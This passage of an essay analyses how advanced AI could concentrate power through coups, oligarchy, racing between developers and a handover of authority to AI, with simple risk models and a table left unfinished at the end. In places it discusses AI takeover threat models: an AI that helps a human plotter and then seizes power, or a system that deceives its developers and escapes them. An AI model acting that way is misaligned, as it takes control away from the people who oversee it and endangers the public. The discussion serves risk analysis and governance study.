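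The leading companies are currently within a few months of each other, so customers can easily switch between them. She argues that this could change if AI greatly accelerated AI research, because the same lead in time would become a much larger lead in capability. If a company is $L$ months ahead of its nearest rival and each month brings as much progress as $r$ months do today, its lead in today's terms is

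$$G = rL$$

A three-month lead equals three months of progress if $r = 1$ and 60 months of progress if $r = 20$. Sixty months is about the time between OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-5. This assumes that the follower reaches each stage exactly $L$ months after the leader. A rival that stole the leader's models or copied its methods would close the gap sooner.

The police and armed forces might then have to rely on the leading company's AI. If the company had trained it to obey the chief executive instead of the government, Cotra thinks this would be like having foreign double agents run the entire US government. Or the company could keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

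The main objection is that a government could act first. It can arrest a company's executives, seize its data centres or cut off their electricity, and it would have a strong reason to do so if it saw the company becoming a rival. Cotra's scenario therefore works only if progress is too fast for officials to understand the danger in time, or if they already depend on the company too much to confront it. A reader called Linch commented on her essay that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely. That would leave the executive branch in control of the AI, so the danger would remain, but the likely plotter would be in the government instead of the company.

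Governments and AI companies have already clashed over who decides what AI may do. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot" in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. The dispute showed that a company can refuse a government's demands, as a general or a civil servant can, but that the government can punish it for refusing.

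### Concentration without a coup

Power could also become extremely concentrated without anyone breaking the law or sending troops into a parliament. Rose Hadshar, one of the three researchers behind the work on AI-enabled coups, develops this idea in a separate article, *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. Power is already unequal. According to the article, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But over two billion live in electoral democracies, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns even 1%.

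In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines an America where AI has made people richer and elections continue. The candidate who offers the most attractive material benefits wins, and most people are content. Meanwhile a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and influences what the public sees and believes. Eventually only a handful of people might make the political decisions that matter.

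Hadshar's explanation depends partly on speed. In an interview with Qureshi, she doubted that checks and balances designed for human speeds and abilities would work for AI. A parliamentary committee might take a year to investigate one decision. If an oligarch's AI workforce could make thousands of such decisions in that year, even an honest committee would fall far behind.

This differs from the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because a few people are still in charge and benefit from the arrangement. It is also hard to tell when this has happened, because rich people already influence elections and foreign policy, and contented voters don't always feel powerless. One test is whether voters could still reverse a major policy that the oligarchs wanted to keep, even if they rarely used that power.

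Hadshar's scenario requires fewer dramatic events than a coup, but the oligarchs must stay in power for a long time. They might quarrel, and one of them might seek public support against the rest, or an outsider could campaign against them all. The oligarchs would then have to persuade or deceive voters, or stop holding honest elections, which would look much more like a coup.

### Estimates of the risk

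nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, puts a number on these possibilities. The pseudonymous writer's post, which also appeared in Forethought's newsletter in late November, gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that people solve alignment, so AI does what its holders intend.

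Anyone who doubts either assumption should expect a lower overall probability from these routes. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century and that people have a 50% chance of aligning it if it does. The probability of all three things happening would be

$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.23 = 0.092$$

or about 9%. The figure therefore can't be set beside Christiano's estimates of an AI takeover as if both described the same future, since his concern is that AI will not do what people intend.

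Most of the risk in the estimate involves a head of government. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. This wouldn't require a coup, because the autocrat would already rule one country and would extend that power to the others. In the other route, the head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company. This alliance would be dangerous because the company would supply the AI and the government would not stop the company.

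Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total. nonplus gives them less weight mainly because the company would have to get past its own government, which could notice it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. Cotra's scenario describes how the government might fail to stop the company.

The writer warns that the estimates have wide ranges and combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a guess into smaller guesses can expose inconsistencies, but it adds no evidence. The cut-off of 25 people is also arbitrary, since a junta of 30 would not count even though life under it might be no different.

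*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares concentrated power with other AI risks, using ratings from a larger group of 272 experts. In a three-round Delphi study in late 2025, the experts gave anonymous ratings, saw each other's reasons and could then change their answers. They rated the severity of risks in their own areas of expertise, dividing their probability for each risk among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic harm, included outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm like the collapse of democracy worldwide.

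| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Misalignment | Outside the top five | About 17% | 9% |

Power centralisation ranked fourth out of 24 risks for average severity, only 0.02 points behind first. It ranked second when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, appearing on 23.5% of their lists, compared with 26.8% for weapons and cyberattacks. The experts also considered it about as likely as misalignment to cause a catastrophe, though people often treat one of these dangers as a distraction from the other.

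The 18% figure is much less alarming than it might sound. Its 95% confidence interval, 12.1% to 24.8%, reflects uncertainty about the experts' average opinion, not about what will happen. The category also included unfair distribution of benefits and greater inequality, so some experts may not have been thinking about coups. A $100 billion loss counted as catastrophic even if nobody died. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter threshold, such as 800 million deaths, produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

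Experts estimated that practical, cost-effective measures would reduce the chance of catastrophe from competition by about 10 percentage points, but from power centralisation by only 7. One expert explained that the organisations developing AI are often those best placed to benefit from it, so their advantage reinforces itself. But the experts may have imagined different measures, because the study described mitigation only briefly.

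### From concentrated power to mass death

A coup would disempower most people, but it wouldn't necessarily kill them. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step between an initial failure and a permanent catastrophe needs its own explanation. By this standard, showing that a few people could seize power doesn't show that a catastrophe would follow. Someone who expects a dictator with AI to kill millions has to explain why he would want to, or how he might do it unintentionally, and why nobody would stop him.

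The political scientist R. J. Rummel used the word "democide" for the murder of people by governments, including genocide, political killings and deaths from forced labour. In *Death by Government* (1994), he estimated about 169 million victims between 1900 and 1987, several times the number who died in battle. He attributed about 138 million of these deaths to totalitarian governments, 29 million to authoritarian ones and 2 million to democracies. He concluded from this history that the more power a government has, the more it can kill on the whims of its leaders.

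Critics have found serious problems with Rummel's numbers. He collected published estimates of widely varying quality and chose a figure between the high and low ones. Tomislav Dulić checked the figures for Yugoslavia and concluded that unreliable sources had made them much too high. Rummel's estimate that the Soviet Union killed about 62 million people is more than twice what most historians have found since its archives opened. His figures for democracies also depend on how he counted colonial killings, because several colonial powers were democracies at home. He later raised his estimate of those killings to about 50 million.

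Even much lower totals would leave a large gap between dictatorships and democracies, but it is harder to tell what caused the gap. Dictatorships often come to power during wars and revolutions, which are dangerous for other reasons, and Krain found that openings in the political order predicted mass killing better than concentrated power did. Most autocrats never commit mass murder. Rummel's evidence therefore suggests that unchecked power makes mass killing easier, but not that such power usually leads to it.

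China's Great Leap Forward shows how a leader with unchecked power can kill people without planning to. In 1958, Mao Zedong began a campaign to industrialise the country quickly and merge its farms into huge communes. Local officials competed to report impossibly large harvests, and the state took grain as if the reports were true. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in the summer of 1959, Mao dismissed him and purged people accused of similar views, which made other officials afraid to report hunger.

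China exported about 4 million tonnes of grain that year, enough to feed about 20 million people for a year at 200 kilograms each. Estimates of the death toll by 1962 range from about 15 million to 45 million. Rummel at first left most of these deaths out of his total because he thought Mao hadn't intended them. In 2005 he changed his mind and added 38 million, which roughly doubled his figure for Mao. So a large part of his total depends on a disputed judgement about what Mao knew and wanted.

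The famine is relevant to AI whether or not it counts as murder, because Mao's government needed the peasants' grain and labour, and this didn't save them. Someone who could make Mao stop might have saved them. Honest AI advisers might prevent some such mistakes, because they would have no careers to protect and could count the grain accurately. But a ruler could train his AI advisers to agree with him. An AI-rich economy would probably be less vulnerable to famine than China was in 1959, but a ruler could still make other terrible mistakes, such as starting a war.

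Duration is another reason to worry about AI-enabled rule. In Kim's data, leaders who had not come to power through a revolution started a mass killing in about 0.3% of years. If the yearly probability $h$ stayed constant, the chance of at least one mass killing in $T$ years would be

$$1-(1-h)^T$$

With $h = 0.003$, this is about 14% over 50 years and 78% over 500. Past dictators died or lost power long before 500 years had passed, but a regime that nobody could overthrow might last that long. These figures shouldn't be treated as a forecast, though. Valentino and van der Maat both link mass killing to threats that leaders want to remove, so a completely secure ruler might have less reason to kill. The same ruler would also have less reason to hold back. No past dictator was completely secure, so we can't learn much from them about which effect would be stronger.

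An AI-enabled coup would lead to extinction only if something else also happened, such as a war with weapons that killed the rulers too, or a later loss of control over the AI.

### Safeguards and their weaknesses

Many proposed safeguards are meant to make AI systems refuse to help with a coup, as disobedient people have in the past. An AI could refuse to help postpone an election illegally, for example, just as the Alpha unit's officers refused their orders in 1991. Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to write and enforce rules against misuse, and governments to set principles for how officials may use advanced AI. Cotra would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and to have internal controls that stop a chief executive from secretly changing this.

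This would help only if the AI could tell what the law required. Plotters usually claim to be acting legally, as Yoon did when he said martial law was necessary to protect South Korea's constitutional order. An AI might have to decide whether to obey a president or a court before most people knew what was happening. If its developers made it too reluctant to act, it could obstruct a legitimate government in a real emergency, but an AI that deferred to whoever held office would not stop a president from seizing power. A president who controlled the system could also replace it with a more obedient one, much as he could dismiss a general.

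To counter secret loyalties, Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies audit their AI systems and that governments buy AI for critical purposes from several independent suppliers. If one company's systems turned out to be disloyal, the others might resist or expose them. Using several suppliers works well against a chief executive but less well against a head of state, because every supplier's system might take orders from the head of state. It can even weaken a company's refusal, because the government can turn to another supplier. After Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, OpenAI made its own agreement with the department, though it said the agreement contained similar limits.

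Davidson and colleagues want companies to share their most advanced systems with several groups so that no one group has exclusive access. Cotra suggests that companies should have to sell any model they use internally. Outsiders could then see what the company's AI can do and use it to defend themselves. But a model that helps a government resist a coup might also help a terrorist, and a company that had to release every model might have less time to test each one. Cotra is also wary of trying to keep several companies level, because a closer race would leave them less time to work on alignment.

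Somebody has to enforce all of these measures, and the likely plotters are among the people with the most power to do so. Ball takes his title from James Madison, who warned that "parchment barriers" would not be enough to restrain power. Ball thinks free societies need several centres of power that can check each other, as well as better rules. But he doesn't want to spread AI as widely as possible, because he thinks it would be dangerous if any malicious person could easily harm thousands or millions of others.

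The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 illustrates his worry about rules on paper. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, notes that it leaves audits to the companies' boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. A chief executive who controlled the board could probably get around the accord. The president also signed it, but it constrains the companies, not his use of their AI.

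Weak oversight can be worse than none if it makes people think they are safe. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, describes a study by Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez of six AI systems used for surveillance, predictive policing and manipulating information in both democracies and dictatorships. They looked for "symbolic safeguards", which are accountability procedures without meaningful enforcement that those in power can exploit. The six cases were chosen because they raised concerns, so they can't show how often safeguards fail, but the study does give auditors a specific thing to check, which is whether anyone can stop a system after a complaint.

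Dario Amodei has suggested putting AI under the joint oversight of several democratic governments, because he worries that one government could abuse it as easily as one company could. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that a democratic process would begin by asking people whether they want anyone to build such AI. Joint oversight might also come too late. Amodei said it would take years to arrange, while Cotra fears a lead of a few months could be enough for one company to become more powerful than a state.

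## Whether it matters who holds powerful AI

Joint oversight by democratic governments would help only if the AI obeyed its overseers. Some people doubt that a superintelligence would obey anyone, so they see little point in arguing about who should hold it. Soares takes this view in Yascha Mounk's interview *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, where he says that if anyone builds superintelligence, the most likely outcome is that everybody dies. Others think the outcome would depend almost entirely on who held it, because an obedient superintelligence would magnify its holder's power to do whatever they wanted.

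Both claims can be true, because Soares is describing an AI that disobeys, while people who worry about dictators have an obedient one in mind. Someone who accepts both still has to ask how likely an AI is to obey.

Let $a$ be the chance that the AI obeys its holder, and $h$ the chance that a holder with an obedient AI uses it catastrophically. If we assume that disobedience always ends in catastrophe, the total risk is

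$$(1-a) + ah$$

The table uses invented numbers to compare a fairly trustworthy holder with a dangerous one.

| Chance that the AI obeys | Risk if $h = 0.05$ | Risk if $h = 0.6$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.5% | 96% | 5.5 points |
| 90% | 14.5% | 64% | 49.5 points |

The difference in risk between the holders is $a$ times the difference in $h$, so it grows as obedience becomes more likely. If the AI almost certainly won't obey, replacing a dangerous holder with a trustworthy one still reduces the risk slightly, but the risk remains enormous.

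Alignment research also benefits the public less if a dangerous person holds the AI. Raising $a$ from 10% to 90% cuts the risk by 76 percentage points under the trustworthy holder but by only 32 under the dangerous one.

The comparison so far assumes that both holders have the same chance, $a$, of making the AI obey. In practice, the holder decides how long to test a system and whether to delay it. Suppose the trustworthy holder's care raises $a$ to 30%, while the dangerous holder's stays at 10%. The risk of catastrophe is then 71.5% with the trustworthy holder and 96% with the dangerous one. Greater care accounts for 19 points of the 24.5-point gap, and better aims account for only 5.5. Who holds the AI can therefore matter a great deal even if the AI will probably disobey.

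Care and good aims don't always go together. A dictator who wants an AI to keep him in power has a strong reason to make sure it obeys him. With $a = 0.3$ and $h = 0.6$, a careful dictator produces a risk of 88%, slightly less than the 90.5% from a careless holder with good intentions. Once obedience is likely, the holder with good intentions produces the lower risk.

Nobody knows how much difference it makes if developers are careful. Christiano's coin-flip estimate applied only if they built AI in the fastest and easiest way, so he evidently thinks care makes some difference. But Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, also warned that developers can't yet count on any of the available fixes to work.

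### Building it before someone worse does

A developer that thinks its rivals are less careful, or have worse aims, has a reason to build superintelligence first. OpenAI and Anthropic both began with versions of this argument.

In 2015, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to TIME's *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*. That May, he emailed Elon Musk that stopping its development was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to build it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI that December.

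Within two years, the founders were using the same argument against each other. In September 2017, while they were negotiating over a for-profit version of OpenAI, the researcher Ilya Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and fellow founder Greg Brockman. He wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, could create one, but objected that Musk's own terms would give Musk a path to absolute control. He also asked whether AGI was really Altman's main motivation.

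These emails became public in 2024 through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They are better evidence than a company's press releases because the founders wrote them privately, but all four men were bargaining over shares and titles at the time. The emails at least show how hard it is to estimate $h$, since people who had worked closely together for two years couldn't agree on which of them to trust. Musk left the board in 2018 and started xAI in 2023, and Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence.

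Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start their company in 2021. According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, they have long pitched it as the more responsible of the leading companies. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic gave a different reason for building advanced models, saying that researchers need them to study how to make them safe. The journalist Jasmine Sun, quoted in The Week's *Anthropic*, interprets Amodei as believing that human survival depends on his company getting to superintelligence before OpenAI or the Chinese government.

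Whether a careful developer should join the race depends on what would happen if it stayed out. Let $R_c$ be the risk if the careful developer builds superintelligence and $R_r$ the risk if its rival does. Let $w$ be the careful developer's chance of winning if it enters, and $u$ the chance that the rival would succeed without it. If nobody else is competing, entering reduces the risk when

$$wR_c + (1-w)R_r < uR_r$$

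Suppose the risks are 71.5% and 96%, as before, and each side has an even chance of winning. If the careful developer enters, the average risk is about 84%, which is lower than the 96% risk of staying out when the rival is certain to succeed alone. But if there is a 20% chance that the rival would fail or that a government would stop it, the risk of staying out is only about 77%. With these numbers, the careful developer should enter only if its rival is at least 87% likely to succeed without it.

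The race could also make the careful developer less careful. If hurrying lowered $a$ back to 10%, the developer's own risk would rise to 90.5%, and entering the race would make sense only if the rival was at least 97% likely to succeed.

OpenAI's history gives some reason to worry that trying to beat a rival to powerful AI will make the rival move faster. Its founders wanted to beat Google, but OpenAI's technology then helped push Google into rushing out Bard. We can't know how fast Google would have moved without OpenAI. Google already had many of the best researchers, including some who invented the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, so OpenAI may have sped up a race that would have happened anyway.

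Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator, thinks a careful company can encourage others to build AI just by existing. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, quotes his objection that if Anthropic builds AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Rob Miles, who was debating him, thought Anthropic was well placed to work on safety but also thought it would be better if nobody was moving towards superintelligence.

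Anthropic's own record is mixed. It held back the first version of Claude in 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports Amodei's own list of sacrifices, which includes delaying the company's Mythos model and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. Against this, Zvi relays a list from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that includes deals for $500 billion of computing power and Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Anthropic entered the race to be more careful than its rivals, but in February 2026 it decided it would no longer pause development of a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had released a comparable or better one, as Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported.

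Every company can also accept this argument at once. If each of five companies thinks the other four are worse, all five will race, though at most one of them can be right. AI company leaders now say they can't safely stop alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that they want governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field.

Dean Ball makes a more basic objection in Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026). He asks whether he should envy another country for being faster to build machines that it can't control either. This objection is strong when $a$ is low and care makes little difference, but much weaker if a rival might succeed in making its AI obey.

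### Companies, governments and joint control

If the AI does obey, a good holder would have little reason to misuse it. But incentives are hard to judge in advance, so it also matters whether others could remove a holder who turned out badly.

Suppose others could remove a dangerous holder in time with probability $r$. The remaining chance of catastrophic use is

$$h(1-r)$$

A holder with $h = 0.2$ whom nobody can remove leaves a 20% risk, while a holder with $h = 0.4$ whom others would stop three times out of four leaves a 10% risk. The less certain we are about a holder's character, the more we should care about $r$. Unfortunately, an obedient superintelligence could lower $r$ for every kind of holder.

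| Holder | Main incentives | Who could remove it | How AI might prevent removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Beat competitors and satisfy investors | Its board, its shareholders or the government | It could become more powerful than the government |
| Elected government | Win elections and stay ahead of foreign rivals | Voters, legislators and courts | Obedient forces could help it ignore an election |
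| Autocracy | Keep the ruler in power | Rivals inside the regime, rebels or a foreign army | Loyal AI could replace the people whom a plot needs |
| Several governments | Stop any member from dominating the rest | Other members, by refusing consent | One member could copy the system and act alone |

Companies have no army and need customers, so governments can currently restrain them. Their leaders may still be poor judges of how much power they should have, because confidence in their own motives can make it harder to notice when others have good reason to object. According to a Washington Post report cited by The Week, a former Anthropic employee said many staff thought it was responsible for the company to acquire more power because they believed they were building AI for everyone's benefit.

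An elected government has a better claim to make decisions for a whole country, and voters can dismiss it. But it answers mainly to its own voters, and its leaders may have several years in office before the next election. Even then, a vote removes a president only if the soldiers or machines that enforce the law comply with the result.

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War pitted a company against an elected government. Diplomatic Courier's *It Will Feel Like Tuesday*, an essay by a writer with a background in special operations, traces the dispute to the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. The US military reportedly used Claude in the operation. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then gave the company a Friday deadline to cooperate. If it refused, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private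 production for national defence, or label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cancel its contracts. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the military needs Claude and the second that Claude is too risky to use.

Someone who fears government surveillance will probably be glad that Anthropic refused. But nobody elected Amodei, and a company strong enough to refuse one demand might also refuse a court order or a safety law. Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons was also conditional. In a CBS interview in February 2026, he said they might eventually be "needed for the defense of democracy" if adversaries deployed them first.

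Autocracies are probably the most dangerous of these holders if the AI obeys. The ruler has an incentive to stop other people from removing him, and his advisers may hide bad news from him, as Mao's officials did. Even if an autocrat isn't cruel, his subjects can't be sure that his successor won't be.

Amodei has suggested joint control as an alternative. When a CBS interviewer asked him in September 2026 whether he would give up the technology to the government, he said he would to the right combination of governments. He then said, less definitely, that he didn't know about handing it over but favoured some form of oversight or joint governance by democracies. Oversight would leave Anthropic as the holder, though others could restrain it, while transferring control would make the governments the holder.

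Joint control could reduce misuse if every member had to approve important decisions. If three governments each had a 20% chance of approving a catastrophic use and decided independently, the chance that all three would approve it would be 0.8%. But vetoes also block good decisions. If each government had an 80% chance of approving an urgent and necessary action, all three would approve it only about half the time. Allies facing the same enemy might also make the same mistake.

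The Baruch Plan is a discouraging precedent for sharing control of powerful AI. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. America would have kept its bombs until the system was working, and no country could have vetoed punishment for violations. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb three years later. A country or company that leads in AI would face the same choice between keeping its advantage and persuading others that it will share control.

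### Would a human ruler be better than an AI?

The formula at the start of the section treated disobedience as certain catastrophe. If a disobedient AI causes a catastrophe only with probability $c$, the total risk becomes

$$(1-a)c + ah$$

Making the AI more obedient reduces the risk only if $h$ is smaller than $c$. If the holder is bad enough, people would be safer with an AI that followed its own goals. For example, with $h = 0.6$ and $c = 0.5$, raising $a$ from 10% to 90% would increase the risk from 51% to 59%.

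Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, considers this possibility in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (2025). He argues that an AI of roughly human ability may live up to human moral standards better than a typical person, because developers can reward honesty and kindness and monitor a model closely, whereas evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty. He says chatbots are already more patient than most humans, and that the people most likely to take over the world are probably morally worse than average.

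But the AI systems most likely to take over the world probably also have worse goals than average. Suppose one AI in ten has terrible goals. If those systems each had a 50% chance of taking over and the others a 1% chance, about 85% of AI takeovers would be by systems with terrible goals. We can therefore learn little from the kindness of today's chatbots about a system that had deceived its developers and overthrown a government.

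A human ruler would also care about some things that other people value, such as friendship, beauty or children, and at least one human would be alive. An AI might want something nobody would recognise as worthwhile. But a vengeful dictator could be worse than an indifferent AI in one way, because the dictator could keep people alive to punish them, while the AI might kill them for their resources. Which is worse overall depends on how one compares extinction with lasting oppression, and on what the dictator is like.

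A human coup could make an AI takeover easier. The plotter would have to trust the AI with weapons and plans, and couldn't ask many people to supervise it, because most would oppose the coup. If the AI had goals of its own, it might help the plotter win and then take power for itself. Someone who overlooked this risk, and assumed that a human takeover would prevent an AI takeover and be a tenth as bad, might reach the strange conclusion that it's better to let a person seize power whenever the chance of an AI takeover exceeds 10%. Measures such as auditing models for hidden aims can protect against both kinds of takeover, so people can support them without settling which is worse.

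### Goals that no present group would choose

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed a way to avoid choosing who should hold powerful AI. A superintelligence would act on what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be.

Yudkowsky illustrates part of the idea with two boxes. A man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who understood him would give him box B. Yudkowsky calls a person's better-informed wish their extrapolated volition. The AI would work out such wishes for everyone and act where they agreed, or "cohered". It would need more agreement to act than to refrain from acting.

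One purpose was to leave room for moral progress. If the ancient Greeks had fixed an AI's goals permanently, those goals might have included slavery, and people today are probably wrong about some things too. Yudkowsky also wanted to remove a reason for people to fight over who programs the AI. If every team would install the same procedure, it would matter much less which team won.

The procedure wouldn't make an AI obedient, and Yudkowsky now thinks nobody knows how to give a superintelligence any chosen goal. Even if engineers could do it, someone would still have to decide whose wishes count, how to extrapolate them and how much agreement is enough. Small changes in these rules might produce very different futures, so the programmers would keep a lot of power. People's informed wishes might also not converge, in which case the AI could do very little or settle the disagreement by a rule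 that somebody had picked.

A selfish holder would have no reason to adopt the procedure, so the proposal makes the holder's identity less important only after someone trustworthy enough to use the procedure has won.

What people want can also conflict with what they would want if they were wiser. An AI could override a vote because better-informed voters would have chosen differently. Yudkowsky suggested that a "last judge" might inspect the predicted result and veto it before it took effect. This would guard against an obvious disaster, but it would leave an extraordinary decision to one person, and it couldn't help people who changed their minds a century later.

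### The dispute over handover

In late 2026 the heads of several AI companies publicly argued over whether people should ever give AI systems this kind of authority. Mills (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees favoured handing over important decisions. Her unnamed sources said these employees agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely give authority to superintelligent systems.

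Supporters of handing control to AI start with self-driving cars. They think it makes sense for people to drive much less if statistics show that AI drives more safely. They argue that if AI could also cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control might be unethical. Mills quoted an internal Anthropic slide that describes a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Zvi dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that the company fully approved it.

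Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes letting AI govern but has mixed views about letting it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reports that he compared AI governance to autocracy, whose defenders have claimed since ancient Greece that it makes better decisions than democracy. He doubts this but says people shouldn't give up self-determination for efficiency even if it's true. His argument doesn't depend on alignment failing, because it would also apply to a perfectly benevolent AI.

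His earlier remarks are harder to classify. In February he told the New York Times that people would want to "turn it over" to AI when lives or safety were at stake. He may have meant only automated driving or medical decisions, and he has also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. A passage in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* comes closer to governance, describing a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps using values derived from humans.

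The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* points out that Amodei's reply didn't address his previous remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer that Amodei supports handover from his writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Zvi, who often criticises the company, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public statements. Zvi seems right about the public record on governance, though the passage on distributing resources gives Williams some support. Amodei's denial can't settle what Anthropic's employees want.

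The distinction between tasks and governance may be hard to maintain. In *The Silent Consensus*, an OpenAI essay that gives his own views, Ball imagines a company whose AI does research, negotiates contracts and allocates capital better than even AI-assisted people can. If human involvement only slows the company down, its owners have a reason to stop getting involved. Many such decisions could add up to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, without anyone proposing to give up governance.

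AI research is an important test of where Amodei would draw the line. He says it wouldn't be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision, and that "we may want limits" on such self-improvement. But The Straits Times notes that he didn't specify the limits, and that Anthropic's stock market filing says each Claude model speeds up development of the next. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September.

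Anthropic's rivals have presented themselves as defenders of human control. Altman said a cure for cancer in exchange for losing "all agency and control and voice" would be a terrible sales pitch. Amodei accused some unnamed chief executives of repeating slogans without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). All of them have commercial reasons to look good in this argument. Anthropic had sold shares to the public a week earlier, and handover is unpopular with voters.

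Many people who expect a handover don't want one. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI lab who expected a benevolent AI to rule over people. He said this wasn't his preferred outcome but was much better than everyone dying. Williams reports Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, but without a proper survey it's hard to know how many of these people favour it and how many are resigned to it.

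Zvi doubts that the critics have a workable alternative, apart from not building superintelligence. Barak has at least sketched one, in which AI monitors other AI and aligned systems stay far enough ahead that misaligned ones never become able to endanger the world. As Zvi notes, this would require a cap on the speed of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce it.

Keeping humans in charge still leaves the question of which humans. Ball calls his position "human chauvinism" because he wants people to keep directing their civilisation even if AI systems take part. But The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile account in a student publication, says he would restrict knowledge about advanced AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalise the industry. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also opposes handing control to AI, but Common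 Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes his hope for a future "where all humans have greater agency and empowerment". That would be hard to achieve if only a trusted few could use the most powerful systems.

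## Whether few or many holders are safer

People who don't want to leave AI to a trusted few often call for distributed control, but they use the phrase for arrangements that affect risk in very different ways.

### Four meanings of distributed control

In one arrangement, many people use a system that has a single holder. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* argues that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", but OpenAI's products distribute use much more widely than control. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, while OpenAI decides what the system will do and can close anyone's account. More users mean more people who might ask for help with a weapon, although the company can watch for such requests and refuse them. An account gives people little protection if OpenAI, or a government that controls the company, abuses the technology.

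Control is spread more widely if several developers each build their own systems. Customers and governments can then switch suppliers, and one developer's AI can help defend people against another's. But the developers may race each other, and an AI could escape from any of them.

A developer can also publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw the weights. This spreads control furthest, but only over that model. The developer may be keeping a much better one to itself, and someone with a few chips can't do as much with the published model as a company with a million.

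Finally, several governments or organisations can share authority over one project. Nobody can use the system alone, which makes both tyranny and deliberate destruction harder. But if the system is misaligned, all the partners could lose control of it at once.

### Risk with 1, 10 and 50 holders

A simple model shows why neither one holder nor a great many may be safest. Suppose each holder independently has a 1% chance of causing a mass catastrophe, whether deliberately or by accident. With $n$ holders, the chance that at least one does is

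$$1-0.99^n$$

This is 1% for one holder, 9.6% for 10 and 39.5% for 50. Suppose also that the chance of tyranny is 30% with one holder, 10% with 10 and 2% with 50, because rivals can resist anyone who tries to dominate them. If $T_n$ is the chance of tyranny and the two dangers are independent, the chance of suffering at least one of them is

$$1-0.99^n(1-T_n)$$

| Holders | Mass catastrophe | Tyranny | Either | Either, with strong mutual defence | Either, with a 20% chance of a fatal shared flaw |
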